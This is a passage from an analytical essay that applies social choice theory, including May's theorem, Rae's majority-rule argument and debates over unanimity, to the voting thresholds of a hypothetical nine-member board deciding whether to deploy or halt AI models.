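Deadlocks can also be hard to escape. Goodin and List derive a trade-off between the size of the group that can veto and the number of members who may have to change their votes to end a deadlock. If either outcome requires six votes, four members can block it, and two changed votes are always enough to reach either outcome. If seven votes are required, it may take four changes, since a board split 3–6 needs four more votes to deploy. If unanimity is required, it may take eight.

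A deadlock can also favour one side, even when no rule names that side as the default. Goodin and List give the example of Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, in which a candidate needed the support of more than half of all registered voters. Turnout was so low that many seats stayed empty, which in effect helped the Communist Party and the old elite. Likewise, if an AI board could not decide about a training run, the deadlock would favour whoever controlled the computers, usually a company that wanted the run to continue.

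Some default must therefore apply, and the question is who or what sets it. Goodin and List avoid naming an outcome in their proposals. One proposal is to let lower levels of government decide whatever the higher level cannot, as in federal systems. This suits matters that each place can settle for itself, but it suits AI less well, because a model released in one country can soon be in use in the others, and the most permissive member would often decide for everyone.

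The political theorists Brian Barry and Russell Hardin regard the appeal courts' way of settling ties as a breach of May's neutrality condition, because it favours whatever the lower court decided. Goodin and List reply that the practice favours a separate decision-maker rather than a particular outcome, since the lower court could have ruled either way. This reply seems right for courts, but it would be less convincing if an AI board's deadlocks went back to the company that built the model, because everyone would know what the company would decide.

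Judicial extrapolation, as Goodin and List call it, is a more promising idea for AI. An authority works out what follows from things that a large majority has already accepted. Suppose seven of the nine members have agreed that any model able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack must stop training, and seven agree that this model can do so. At most two members reject the rule and at most two reject the finding, so at least five accept both and, if they are consistent, must accept a halt. At most four could consistently oppose it, so an official who ordered the halt would not be overriding the seven members needed to decide the question. Longer chains of reasoning need larger majorities, and the method only works if the board agreed on the rule beforehand. Still, it resolves a deadlock using premises that both sides may have voted for.

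Goodin and List also describe a case with a middle outcome. For a drug with mild benefits and mild side effects, the state might require 90 percent certainty that the drug works before licensing it, and 90 percent certainty that it is harmful on balance before banning it. If the evidence met neither standard, shops could sell the drug without official approval. An AI board could allow a similar middle outcome, such as supervised use by a few outside testers. That would make deadlocks less damaging, but the middle outcome would still be a default, and members could disagree about whether it was closer to deploying or to halting.

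### When there are more than two options

May's theorem also doesn't apply once there is a middle outcome, because it covers only two alternatives. With three or more, fairness to the alternatives no longer points to a single rule. Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, extend May's conditions to ballots on which each person votes for one option, and show that only plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins, satisfies them. If members rank the options instead, other neutral rules become available. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) makes a similar argument for Minimax, which chooses the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

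These rules can disagree. Suppose four members want full release, three want a halt and two want a restricted release, which is everyone else's second choice. Plurality rule chooses full release, with four of the nine votes. Minimax chooses restricted release, because it beats full release 5–4 and a halt 6–3 in head-to-head votes. Both rules are neutral. Osborne proves that with at least three voters and three options, no rule can, for all possible preferences, satisfy anonymity, neutrality, a suitable form of positive responsiveness and the requirement that removing an unchosen option leaves the choice unchanged.

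A critic of unequal thresholds can still object to the rule of 7 and 3, but can no longer say that fairness to the options leaves only one alternative to it, unless the board really has only two options. Somebody also has to decide which two options go to a vote, and a neutral rule does not stop a chair from keeping restricted release off the agenda.

### The price of an unequal rule

Even with two options, May's theorem assumes neutrality and gives no reason to want it. The proof shows that a board that wants all four conditions must use simple majority. Someone who prefers to require seven votes to deploy and three to halt can accept the proof and reply that they meant to give up neutrality. The theorem shows that their rule can't meet all four conditions, but not whether giving up neutrality is a mistake.

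Social choice theorists mostly acknowledge this. Goodin and List limit their defence of May's conditions to ordinary electoral decisions, and accept that some of the conditions might have to be relaxed where there is good reason to treat the options differently, as in some jury decisions and referendums. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, find neutrality hard to dispute when people are electing candidates, but accept that one might favour the status quo on constitutional amendments by requiring overwhelming support for change.

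Once a training run is under way, continuing it is the status quo, so this allowance could support a high threshold for releasing a new model but not a low threshold for stopping a run.

Dasgupta and Maskin's work also shows how much depends on neutrality, a condition that can look like a technicality. They argue, without using positive responsiveness, that with many voters and at least three options, majority rule satisfies a set of attractive conditions for a wider range of voters' preferences than essentially any other rule. But in an earlier version of the paper (1998), they replaced neutrality with a weaker condition and found that a unanimity rule, which is close to the opposite of majority rule, did comparably well. Under that rule, a fixed ranking of the options holds unless everyone agrees to depart from it.

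Osborne's reason for keeping neutrality is that if an option such as the status quo deserves priority, the members' preferences should already reflect it. In the case of AI, a member who thinks a model is probably safe but fears a small chance of catastrophe can vote to halt. When six members vote to deploy, they have presumably weighed that chance and still think release is worth it, so requiring a seventh vote counts the danger twice.

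The Law & Liberty essay can be read as answering this when it replies to May that a departure from neutrality needs a justification and may well have one. Its author, the legal scholar Michael Rappaport, gives two examples from his work with John McGinnis. They argue that spending laws should require a supermajority because special interests tend to push them through, and a higher threshold offsets that influence. They also argue that constitutional provisions should require a supermajority because they last a long time and are hard to repeal, and so need to be better than ordinary laws. These arguments are about how the votes come about or how hard it is to correct a mistake, and neither assumes that any particular spending law or provision is bad.

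The argument about special interests carries over to AI fairly easily. Suppose three of the nine members would vote to deploy anything because of pressure from industry, while the other six judge each model on its merits. Requiring seven votes then amounts to requiring four of those six, an ordinary majority. If only one member is under such pressure, seven votes means six of the other eight, which goes well beyond offsetting the bias. And if three members would vote to halt anything, perhaps because their countries have no AI companies and fear falling further behind, the same reasoning supports making deployment easier. Rappaport's reply therefore makes the right threshold depend on how many members are biased and in which direction, which could change, so it is not a case for caution as such.

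### Neutrality as part of political equality

Rappaport goes further and argues that democracy has to be justified by its results, so a "contestable and abstract notion of equality" is not a good enough reason to use an inferior system. Those who think neutrality matters in itself would deny that the notion is so abstract. Goodin and List quote the political theorist Charles Beitz, who sees anonymity and neutrality together as expressing the idea that a fair method treats each person's preference equally, and Bruce Ackerman's principle that each citizen's opinion is "at least as good as any other's". In 1951, a year before May's article, Neil Reimer complained that supermajority rules give more weight to the views of each person in the minority than to those of each person in the majority.

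Reimer's complaint is literally true of the nine-member board. Requiring seven votes to deploy and three to halt gives the same results as counting each vote to halt three times, counting each vote to deploy once, and taking a simple majority. With six votes to deploy and three to halt, the halt wins by nine points to six. With seven to deploy and two to halt, deployment wins by seven points to six.

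But any board member can use the triple weight by voting to halt. The board therefore treats its members equally if political equality means having the same opportunities under the rules. If it means giving members' actual judgments the same weight, the board does not treat them equally, even though its rule is anonymous. Dasgupta and Maskin, for instance, link only anonymity to equality among voters, and they value neutrality because it prevents discrimination against candidates. Candidates for office can be treated unfairly because they are people, but a halt is not a person, so on an AI board the objection has to be that the rule is unfair to members who want to deploy. The political scientist Anthony McGann has argued for this step from favouring an outcome to favouring the voters who want it.

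The equality argument seems strongest when the members represent people with equal claims to decide, and when the same people keep losing. It is weaker when applied to a company's panel of safety reviewers, who are appointed for their expertise and do not represent anyone. Goodin and List make a similar exception for some expert panels, where there may be good reason to treat even the voters unequally. An international board falls in between. Its members represent populations of very different sizes, so one vote per government is already far from one vote per person, and simple majority rule would not correct that. Rae's argument about each voter's chance of getting the outcome they want defends majority rule without relying on equality, but it depends on how much each voter has at stake on each side.

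## Rae's case for simple majority, and what unequal stakes do to it

A board member who did not care about equality might still choose simple majority out of self-interest. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which voting rule a member would want if she did not know which side she would be on and wanted the committee to overrule her as rarely as possible. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had suggested in 1962 that simple majority would tend to do best in such cases, but Rae notes that they did not prove it.

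Rae counts two ways a committee can disappoint a member. It can reject a proposal she supports, or adopt one she opposes. If the proposal is to deploy an AI model, the first is an unwanted halt and the second is an unwanted deployment. Rae assumes that members vote independently, that each is equally likely to vote either way, and that every issue matters equally to everyone. He knew the last assumption was a large one, but made it because he thought comparing how strongly people feel was intractable.

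### The nine-member board under Rae's assumptions

Nine members can vote in 512 ways, all equally likely. If deployment needs five votes, a given member gets an unwanted halt in 93 of them and an unwanted deployment in another 93. If it needs seven, she gets an unwanted halt in 219 and an unwanted deployment in only 9. The higher threshold therefore gives her 84 fewer unwanted deployments but 126 more unwanted halts.

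There is a quicker way to get the total. If deployment needs q votes, her own vote decides the result only when exactly q − 1 of the other members vote to deploy. In those cases she always gets her way. In all the others the result doesn't depend on her vote, so she gets her way half the time. With n members, her overall chance is

1/2 + C(n−1, q−1)/2ⁿ

where C(n−1, q−1) is the number of ways to pick q − 1 of the other members. On a board of nine there are 70 ways to pick four of the other eight, 28 ways to pick six and one way to pick all eight. She therefore gets her way 63.7 percent of the time if deployment needs five votes, 55.5 percent if it needs seven and 50.2 percent if it needs nine. Under unanimity she does hardly better than if the board ignored the votes and tossed a coin.

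Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result for committees of any size: simple majority is the only rule that minimises a typical member's chance of being on the losing side. In a committee with an even number of members, a threshold of exactly half does equally well, which is simple majority with ties going to the proposal.

One way to prove the theorem is to consider each possible split separately, as *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* (Azrieli, 2015) does for a more general result. Suppose six members vote to deploy and three to halt. The six could be any of 84 groups, and a given member belongs to 56 of them. She is therefore twice as likely to be among the six as among the three, so if she doesn't know which side she is on, she wants the six to win. The same reasoning favours the larger side at every other split, so she prefers simple majority, under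 which the larger side always wins.

This proof requires all members to have the same odds of favouring deployment, but those odds need not be even. If each member favours deployment three times in four, she gets her way 75.8 percent of the time under simple majority and 66.7 percent when deployment needs seven votes. If each favours a halt three times in four, the figures are 75.8 and 75.1 percent, so the higher threshold makes very little difference to members who would rarely vote to deploy.

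### The larger side wins at every split

A shorter argument for simple majority doesn't use probabilities. Simple majority always satisfies the larger side, so no rule can satisfy more members, and any other threshold satisfies fewer at some splits. If deployment needs seven votes, it fails when five or six members support it, which disappoints them instead of the four or three who oppose it. If each member votes by coin toss, this happens 41 percent of the time, and an average of 5.0 members get the outcome they voted for, compared with 5.7 under simple majority.

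This argument considers each possible split of the votes separately, so it also holds when members' votes are correlated. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, make this point for the case in which everyone cares equally. It matters for an AI board because the members would read the same test results and would often agree for that reason.

Members might also coordinate deliberately. In Rae's example, each member of a committee of five gets her way 11 times in 16 under simple majority. If three of them agree to settle their differences by majority among themselves and then vote together, each of the three gets her way 12 times in 16. On the board of nine, a bloc of five could raise its members' chances from 63.7 to 68.8 percent in the same way, while the other four would fall to 50 percent. Simple majority is the best rule for a typical member, but it doesn't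 stop some members from doing better at the expense of the rest.

Rae's argument is less about neutrality than about majorities getting their way. Suppose the board tried to meet the neutrality objection by requiring seven votes for either outcome and tossing a coin if neither side had seven. Under Rae's assumptions, each member would get her way 55.5 percent of the time, exactly as she does when deployment needs seven votes and a halt wins otherwise. Schmitz and Tröger prove that the two kinds of rule are equally good whenever both options are equally likely to attract support of any given strength. Rae's argument counts against both rules because a majority can lose under either, to a minority that the rule favours or to a coin toss.

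### Members who know their side

The argument changes if members know what they will want. Suppose deployment needs seven of nine votes and the other eight members vote by coin toss. A member who always wants a halt then gets her way 96.5 percent of the time, while one who always wants to deploy gets her way 14.5 percent of the time. The typical member's 55.5 percent is the average of the two. Under simple majority both would get their way 63.7 percent of the time, so the member who wants a halt would lose a great deal by agreeing to that rule.

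Schmitz and Tröger offer a partial repair. If the members agree to consider only rules that treat all members alike and both options alike, and their preferences are independent, simple majority is the best rule for every member, even after each has learned which side she is on. Those who want to deploy and those who want to halt would both prefer the 63.7 percent chance of getting their way under simple majority to the 55.5 percent chance under the symmetrical rule of seven. But this repair assumes neutrality between the options, so it cannot justify it.

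Members who know their leanings may also want to change the rule. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) studies which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to keep them. Its model can be applied to a nine-member board on which five members each expect to favour a halt nine times in ten, and the other four each expect to favour deployment just as often. The five would do best if deployment required seven votes. Raising the threshold from five votes to seven would increase each one's chance of getting their way from 75.9 to 90.1 percent, and cut the chance for each of the other four from 38.1 to 10.6 percent.

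If the board also changes its rules by simple majority, the five can make this change. Undoing it might then take seven votes, which the five could block. So a bare majority can use a neutral rule to adopt one that is neither neutral nor easy to reverse. Barbera and Jackson's remedy is to require more votes for changing the rule than for ordinary decisions. Here, requiring six votes would block the change, since only five members want a higher threshold. People who object to supermajorities for deployment may therefore need a supermajority requirement for rule changes to protect simple majority.

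The conflict is sharper when the camps never change. If six members always want to deploy and three always want to halt, the same three lose every vote under simple majority, and the same six lose every vote if deployment needs seven votes. Simple majority still disappoints fewer members, but the three no longer have any prospect of winning a later vote.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

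Rae's assumption that every issue matters equally to everyone is the easiest to dispute in the case of AI. Rae saw that his result might not hold without it. He suggests, for example, that a conservative would mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability.

Suppose each member who wanted to deploy loses *a* when the board halts, and each member who wanted to halt loses *b* when the board deploys. If *x* of the *n* members vote to deploy, the members lose *xa* in total from a halt and (*n* − *x*)*b* from deployment. Deployment causes the smaller loss when *xa* is larger than (*n* − *x*)*b*, that is, when the share of members in favour, *x*/*n*, exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). Schmitz and Tröger (2006), in *Garbled Elections*, derive the same threshold for public projects such as a bridge or a smoking ban.

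If a and b are equal, the threshold is one half, as in Rae's result. If an unwanted deployment is three times as bad as an unwanted halt, the threshold is three quarters. With nine voters, three quarters is 6.75, so deployment should need seven votes.

Rae's own counts give the same answer. If b equals 3a, a member loses 93a + 3 × 93a, or 372a, from the 93 unwanted halts and 93 unwanted deployments under simple majority. She loses 274a with a threshold of six, 246a with seven, 250a with eight and 255a with nine. The table shows how each threshold affects different members if the others vote by coin toss, and the ratios of b to a for which it is best.

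| Votes needed to deploy | Typical member gets her way | Member who always wants a halt | Member who always wants to deploy | Best when b/a is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% | 0.8 and 1.25 |
| 6 | 60.9% | 85.5% | 36.3% | 1.25 and 2 |
| 7 | 55.5% | 96.5% | 14.5% | 2 and 3.5 |
| 8 | 51.6% | 99.6% | 3.5% | 3.5 and 8 |
| 9 | 50.2% | 100% | 0.4% | 8 and infinity |

So a member behind Rae's veil of ignorance could choose the rule of seven votes to deploy and three to halt, out of the same self-interest that led her to simple majority. She would accept being overruled more often in exchange for being overruled less often when it hurt her most. The rule is equivalent to counting each vote to halt three times. One reason for that weight is that members who vote to halt have, on average, three times as much to lose as those who vote to deploy.

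The best threshold depends on how bad a mistaken halt would be relative to a mistaken deployment, not on how bad both would be. If each were a hundred times worse than an ordinary policy error, the best threshold would still be one half. This argument therefore gives no reason to require a large majority for decisions about AI just because they are important, though Rousseau held that the size of a majority should depend on the importance of the question.

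The ratio also has to concern deployment and halting rather than change and stability. Rae's conservative, who favors the status quo, would make it harder to stop a training run already under way. The case for an easy halt needs the further claim that wrongly continuing usually does more harm than wrongly stopping.

Even when the ratio is right, the gain from the best threshold can be small. Each member would lose 256 if the board never deployed anything, compared with 246 under the seven-vote rule. If members are equally likely to favour or oppose deployment, and an unwanted deployment is three times as bad as a missed one, deployment usually does more harm than good, so almost any rule that prevents it does well. Voting helps more when members often agree that a model should be released. If each member favours deployment three times in four, at least seven vote for it 60 percent of the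 time, and members lose about 31 percent less than they would under a permanent ban. The best threshold is still seven, because the best share of votes to require doesn't depend on the members' leanings or their number.

### Members with different amounts at stake

The stakes formula uses averages, but the members of a real board would care to different degrees. Schmitz and Tröger prove in the 2006 paper that when members are alike in advance and have independent preferences, no rule without payments beats the best threshold, even one that asks members how strongly they feel. If claiming to care a great deal gave a member more influence, every member would claim it.

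Even the best available rule may be a poor one, because a member who barely cares has the same vote as one who cares enormously. Schmitz and Tröger calculate the share of the possible gain over a coin toss that the best threshold is guaranteed to achieve. With a hundred voters who are equally likely to favour either option, and equal average stakes on both sides, the guaranteed share is 71 percent if nobody cares more than twice the average. It falls to 32 percent if some may care ten times the average. For a board of nine with no limit on how much anyone may care, their formula gives 27 percent.

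Simple majority can also fail when neither option has higher stakes in general. Schmitz and Tröger's 2010 paper shows that in such cases simple majority is best if members' preferences are independent, or if they are positively related in such a way that a member who feels strongly can expect others to lean the same way. It may not be best if the smaller side tends to care more. In one of their examples, with three members, a lone dissenter usually has more at stake than the other two combined. A board of three would then do better to decide by vote only when it is unanimous, and otherwise toss a coin.

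Similarly, an AI model might slightly benefit most countries while exposing one country's power grid to attack. But a minority could also care intensely about releasing a model, perhaps for its use in medicine, so strong feeling in a minority justifies protecting minorities on both sides. A lower threshold for halting makes sense only if the minorities who want a halt usually have more at stake than the minorities who want to deploy.

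Azrieli finds that simple majority is the best rule that gives everyone one vote, even if some members care far more than others, as long as two conditions hold. Each member must have as much to lose from an unwanted halt as from an unwanted deployment, and all must be equally likely to favour deployment. In the published version of the paper, Azrieli notes that simple majority can fail if members also differ in how likely they are to favour each option, and gives an example with four members. One has the most at stake and nearly always favours the first option, one has the least at stake and nearly always favours the second, and the other two could go either way. In a 2–2 split, the first option should win because its supporters probably have more at stake.

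On an AI board, unequal stakes could justify an unequal threshold in either direction. They would favour halting if the countries most exposed to cyberattacks usually wanted a halt, and deployment if the countries with the largest AI companies had the most at stake and usually wanted to deploy.

A board that knew which members had more at stake could instead give them more votes. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) shows that the rule with the greatest total benefit weights each member's vote by how much that member can expect to gain from getting its way. Suppose eight members would each lose 1 from an unwanted halt and 3 from an unwanted deployment, while the ninth, which hosts the AI companies, would lose 10 from an unwanted halt and 3 from an unwanted deployment. The rule with the smallest total loss would let the host and any four others deploy a model,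 but would require seven votes if the host were opposed. Weighting votes by stakes can therefore undermine anonymity as well as neutrality, and an argument that began by favouring caution can lead to extra votes for the country with the most to gain from deployment.

Large elections are different, because people can stay at home. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, find that if voting is voluntary and takes some effort, people who care more turn out more, and simple majority then picks the option with the greater total benefit. In such an election, a two-thirds rule would give the protected side's preferences four times as much weight as the other side's. If everyone voted, the same rule would suit stakes of only two to one. This could matter for a referendum on AI, but when all nine members of a board vote, turnout doesn't show how much each of them cares.

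Rae's question also has an answer when the board can choose among full release, restricted release and a halt. *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings* (Hörner, Mayer and Napel, 2025) compares four common methods for choosing among three or more options. Of these, plurality rule gives a member the best chance of getting her first choice if all votes have equal weight.

### Who decides the ratio

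A board cannot learn the ratio of b to a from any of these results. Schmitz and Tröger assume that the rule's designer knows it. Members of an AI board would probably disagree about the ratio for the same reasons they disagreed about the model.

Suppose six members think a model is safe, and three think it has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The three may lose an enormous amount from deployment if they are right about the risk, but little if the six are right. So the board cannot say how large b is without taking a view on whether the model is dangerous. The three could argue for a ratio above eight, which would require unanimity. The six could reply that delay also harms people, and that the ratio is close to one. A charter that required seven votes on the ground that the ratio was three would have settled much of this argument before anyone examined the model.

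The board could try to avoid the problem by measuring how strongly members feel, without judging who is right. Both sides might agree that the three are more upset about losing than the six would be. But then the rule would reward members for expressing alarm, including a government that did so because it was behind in AI and wanted others to slow down.

People can also dispute which option should get the advantage. Schmitz and Tröger point out that a rule with unequal thresholds requires everyone to recognise which option it favours. In an election between two candidates, each side would want the advantage for its own candidate. Halting and deploying usually seem distinct enough, but a board might have to decide whether to replace a flawed model already in use with a more capable one that has passed more tests. Each side could then describe its choice as the cautious one.

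A fixed ratio is easier to defend if the members agree on it before they know which side they will usually be on. For example, each member could propose a ratio and the group could adopt the median, which would give no side an advantage in advance. This would come closest to the choice Rae imagined. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would find it hard to choose this way, because they already know which of them have large AI companies.

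## Unanimity as a privilege for those who gain from the status quo

Governments that know which side they will usually be on can still protect themselves by insisting that nothing happen without their consent. A government with a veto does not have to trust the others' judgment or goodwill, because it can refuse anything that would harm it. Supermajority rules have some of the same appeal, since the more votes a decision needs, the fewer voters it can override. Critics reply that a refusal also has consequences for other people.

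### The case for unanimous consent

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued for unanimity in an 1896 treatise on taxation. He wanted taxes to work like ordinary purchases, in which nobody has to pay more for a thing than they believe it is worth. Parliament would therefore vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and everyone would have to agree. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) quotes his reasoning. If a project is worth more than it costs, the cost can be divided so that every party is better off and can vote for it. If no division won everyone's support, Wicksell took this as proof that the project was not worth the sacrifice.

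Wicksell was a social reformer, and he expected his rule to enlarge the state. He thought people would stop resisting useful projects once they knew that nobody could charge them more than they had agreed to pay. But he worried that a minority with a veto would obstruct, and he was willing to accept less than unanimity. The Libertarianism.org entry *Wicksell, Knut* gives his figures as three quarters or seven eighths.

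James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock extended the argument to collective decisions in general in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* discusses an oil field where many owners drill into the same pool. Each owner's drilling leaves less for the rest, so they might all welcome a joint limit. But if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with more modern equipment may get a quota that suits the others and hurts him, and he can neither prevent it nor claim compensation. He can be sure the limit won't harm him only if it requires his consent. A country with the most advanced AI chips would be in a similar position on a nine-member board. It might want a common limit on training runs but fear the one the other eight would choose.

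Buchanan and Tullock don't recommend unanimity for everything. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm each member can expect from other people's decisions but makes decisions harder to reach, and the best rule minimizes the combined burden. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) defends Buchanan against critics who overlook this. It accepts that giving everyone a veto over government action would cripple a government, but points out that Buchanan distinguished everyday politics from the choice of constitutional rules, and wanted unanimity for the rules. Nine governments could likewise agree unanimously on a charter that lets five or seven of them make later decisions.

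The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard read the book in manuscript in 1960 and thought this step undermined the argument. Mises Institute's *Rothbard on The Calculus of Consent* quotes the memo in which he complains that Buchanan and Tullock treat consent to the rules as consent to whatever the government does under them. Rothbard also denied that people choose a constitution without knowing how it will affect them. A professional thief knows that weaker laws against stealing would help him. A government that hosts a leading AI company would likewise know which voting rule to ask for.

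Rothbard also rejected "relative unanimity", and an example shows what is lost when one vote is no longer needed. Suppose releasing a model would benefit each of eight governments by 10 and leave the ninth worse off by 5. If release takes nine votes, the ninth can insist on compensation, and all nine can gain. If it takes eight, the others can release the model without compensating the ninth. Buchanan and Tullock's guarantee is that *each* member is safe, so it fails if even one can be outvoted. Rae therefore sees no difference in kind between a rule that needs every vote but one and simple majority, or even dictatorship.

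Full unanimity has its own problems. The ninth government would lose only 5, but it could hold out for almost all of the 80 that the others stand to gain. Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, gives this risk of blackmail as one reason Wicksell retreated to large majorities. There may also be no sum that the ninth government would accept if it thinks the model could kill much of its population.

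### A refusal is also a decision

The political theorist Brian Barry stated the basic complaint in 1965, as quoted by Goodin and List: "It would be impossible to get the requisite majority for the status quo, either!" If resuming training takes seven votes and six of the nine members vote for it, the halt continues with only three votes, even though it also falls short of seven. Barry concluded that a group with no grounds for a presumption either way should decide by simple majority.

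Barry was objecting to a double standard, which a defender could still try to justify. Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* attacks the ideal of universal consent itself. Rae argues that because doing nothing is also a decision, a right of consent for everyone is logically impossible. If one person objects to the run and another objects to a ban, one of them will live under an arrangement they rejected. Giving both of them a veto doesn't help, because they could then have "both refused to change policy and refused to keep it the same", and one of those refusals would have to give way. Compromise doesn't solve the problem either, because it also rules out the other outcomes and someone may object to it too.

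A veto over change therefore cannot protect everyone from being ruled without their consent, because it lets those who like the status quo keep others in it. In Rae's deliberately lopsided example, such a rule would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed someone else's sick child, unless he chose to give up the coat.

A libertarian could answer that forcing a company to stop is morally different from failing to stop it. Rae's argument leaves room for that view, because it establishes only that someone must live with an outcome they didn't consent to, and one imposition might still be worse than the other. But the distinction doesn't clearly favour either side in the case of AI. A ban coerces the developer, while releasing a dangerous model may harm people who never agreed to the risk, so both groups can object to being interfered with.

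Buchanan and Tullock expected bargaining to deal with harms of that kind. Their example is a factory whose smoke bothers the neighbours. If the damage is real, the neighbours can pay the owners to install a device that removes the smoke, a deal everyone can support. They conclude that if no such deal is possible even when bargaining costs nothing, the harm is "only apparent and not real". Rae calls this analysis incorrect.

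Suppose the factory's smoke does 100 of damage and the device to prevent it costs 60. If the factory may pollute until everyone agrees otherwise, the neighbours have to raise at least 60. If they can raise only 40, the smoke continues, and by Buchanan and Tullock's test it was never a real harm. If the factory instead needs the neighbours' consent to pollute, it will buy the device for 60 rather than pay 100 in compensation. The smoke is equally harmful in both cases, but the default determines who pays and, when the victims are poor, whether the smoke stops. People exposed to cyberattacks from a new AI model could seldom afford to pay its developer to hold it back.

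Their theory also depends on what counts as action. In another chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock consider the opposite extreme from unanimity, a rule that lets any one person order collective action. Under that rule, each member can expect the most harm from the others. The nine-member board needs seven votes to deploy and three to halt. If deployment is the collective action, the board's rule is close to unanimity and so looks safe. If a halt is the collective action, because a public body is ordering a company to stop, then three members can order it, which is close to the most dangerous rule. When every member votes, these are the same rule, so whether it rates as safe or dangerous under the theory seems to depend on which choice is labeled the action.

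### Three ways to require consent

Defenders of consent have not all wanted the same thing, and Rae separates three structures that they tend to run together.

In the first structure, which Rae calls stasis, everyone must consent before policy changes. Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity rule works this way. In the second, laissez-faire, everyone must consent before the government acts at all, so existing programmes also need continuing support, while the ordinary law of property stays in force. Rae puts Wicksell here. The third structure, anarchic, requires consent for any policy to continue, including the laws that owners rely on. Rae associates it with the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff and with John C. Calhoun, the nineteenth-century politician from South Carolina. Calhoun opposed a federal tariff that was already law, so a veto over new measures alone would have been little use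 to him.

The differences show when one of nine governments objects to something that the others want.

| Consent needed | No ban on training; eight want one, one objects | A ban exists; eight want to keep it, one objects | A ban exists; eight want to end it, one objects | Laws protect data centres; one objects to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To change policy (stasis) | Training continues | The ban stays | The ban stays | The laws stay |
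| For government to act (laissez-faire) | Training continues | The ban ends | The ban ends | The laws stay |
| For any policy to continue (anarchic) | Training continues | The ban ends | The ban ends | The laws end |

When no ban exists, one objector can keep training going under all three. This should discourage anyone who hopes that a general right of consent would slow AI down. Consent protects a halt only under stasis, and only after someone has introduced one. To protect people from AI training as Wicksell wanted to protect them from taxes, a rule has to require consent for training specifically.

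Rae points out that Wicksell's own rule is not symmetrical with respect to the status quo, because parliament needs unanimity to sustain spending as well as to increase it, but not to cut it. Applied to AI training, this becomes a pause rule that requires near-unanimity to begin or continue a run and lets a minority halt it. If the threshold is three quarters of nine votes, training needs seven votes and a halt needs three. Przeworski knew of no real rule that moved an existing arrangement towards a privileged option unless a large majority objected, but Wicksell had proposed one in 1896.

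Wicksell's reasons are harder to apply elsewhere than his rule. Filoso explains that Wicksell thought consent was fair only if people started from a fair distribution of wealth, and that it was "absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole". He wanted inheritance taxes and land reform to create that distribution. But the rich would lose from these measures and would veto them under his own rule, a conflict he never resolved. Buchanan later required consent without a fair starting point, while the economist Richard Musgrave kept the aim of a fair distribution and let the state redistribute by compulsion.

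An AI agreement would face the same difficulty over chips and existing models. If one country holds most of them when the agreement begins, a rule requiring consent to any redistribution protects its share. Countries with few chips might accept a halt on further training, but the halt would leave them at a disadvantage, and the country with the most chips could refuse any plan to share its capacity.

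### Who gains from each default

McGann builds on Rae to argue that a rule favouring the status quo also favours the voters who value the status quo more. McGann adds that a rule giving one minority extra protection must give some other group correspondingly less. "Protecting minorities" is therefore an incomplete defence of a supermajority rule unless it specifies which minorities gain protection and which groups have less as a result.

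Neither Rae nor McGann was writing about AI, but the same reasoning applies to a board that has halted training and needs seven votes to resume. The halt benefits people exposed to the risk, such as the population of a country with a badly defended power grid. It also benefits a member with its own programme outside the agreement, perhaps a military project that inspectors have not found, because that member can keep training while its vote helps to hold back everyone else. Both governments would vote against resuming, probably citing safety, and the board could not distinguish them by counting votes.

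Even the leading developer may benefit from a halt, depending on what stops. If companies are barred from training new models but can keep selling the ones they have, the company with the best model keeps its lead and no longer has to spend money to defend it.

If training is under way and stopping it takes seven votes, the leading developer and its host government gain more directly, because their system becomes more capable with every month that stopping is delayed. The rule also benefits people waiting for what the system might provide, such as patients whose disease has no treatment, if better models would help researchers find one. Those people did not consent to waiting, just as the people near the power grid did not consent to the risk.

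Each default therefore protects someone powerful and someone vulnerable. This makes the AI case harder than the fur coat example, where the rule plainly favours the person who least needs its protection. Rae's argument does not imply that an unequal threshold always serves the strong, or that a protected halt always serves the weak.

The size of the group that holds the veto also determines how many votes an interested party has to win over. Rae quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning in *The Federalist* that if a country needed a large majority to make peace, an ally that wanted the war to continue could use "bribes and intrigues" to prevent peace. On the board of nine, a developer that wants to continue a run needs three friendly governments if stopping takes seven votes, five under simple majority, and seven if three votes can halt it. If three votes are enough for a halt, a country with a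 secret programme would need only those three to keep the halt in place. Lowering the number of votes needed for a halt therefore makes it harder for the developer to capture the board and easier for the country with the secret programme to do so.

### Replies to the critique

Tullock's *Comment on Rae's “The Limits of Consensual Decision”* (1975) defends consent partly by pointing to markets. When a trade affects only the people who make it, they all agree to it and no one loses. Tullock thinks most market transactions come close to this because their effects on others are trivial. He also cites economists who argue that some redistribution could win the agreement of those who pay for it, so the owner of the fur coat might help the child willingly. Removing the veto would not necessarily do much for the poor, since by Tullock's account modern welfare states mostly move money between members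 of the middle class.

The point about markets seems weak for frontier AI, because the dispute is about models whose effects on other people might be very large. The point about redistribution is better, because even if a veto favours somebody, a majority might still treat the losers badly. A majority of governments might, for example, release a model whose risks fell mainly on countries outside the board. Rae answered Tullock in the same year with *Rejoinder to "Comment" by Gordon Tullock*. He had already conceded in his original article that other voting rules share many of unanimity's faults. For instance, a majority can also pass up changes that would benefit everyone, and majority voting invites strategic manipulation.

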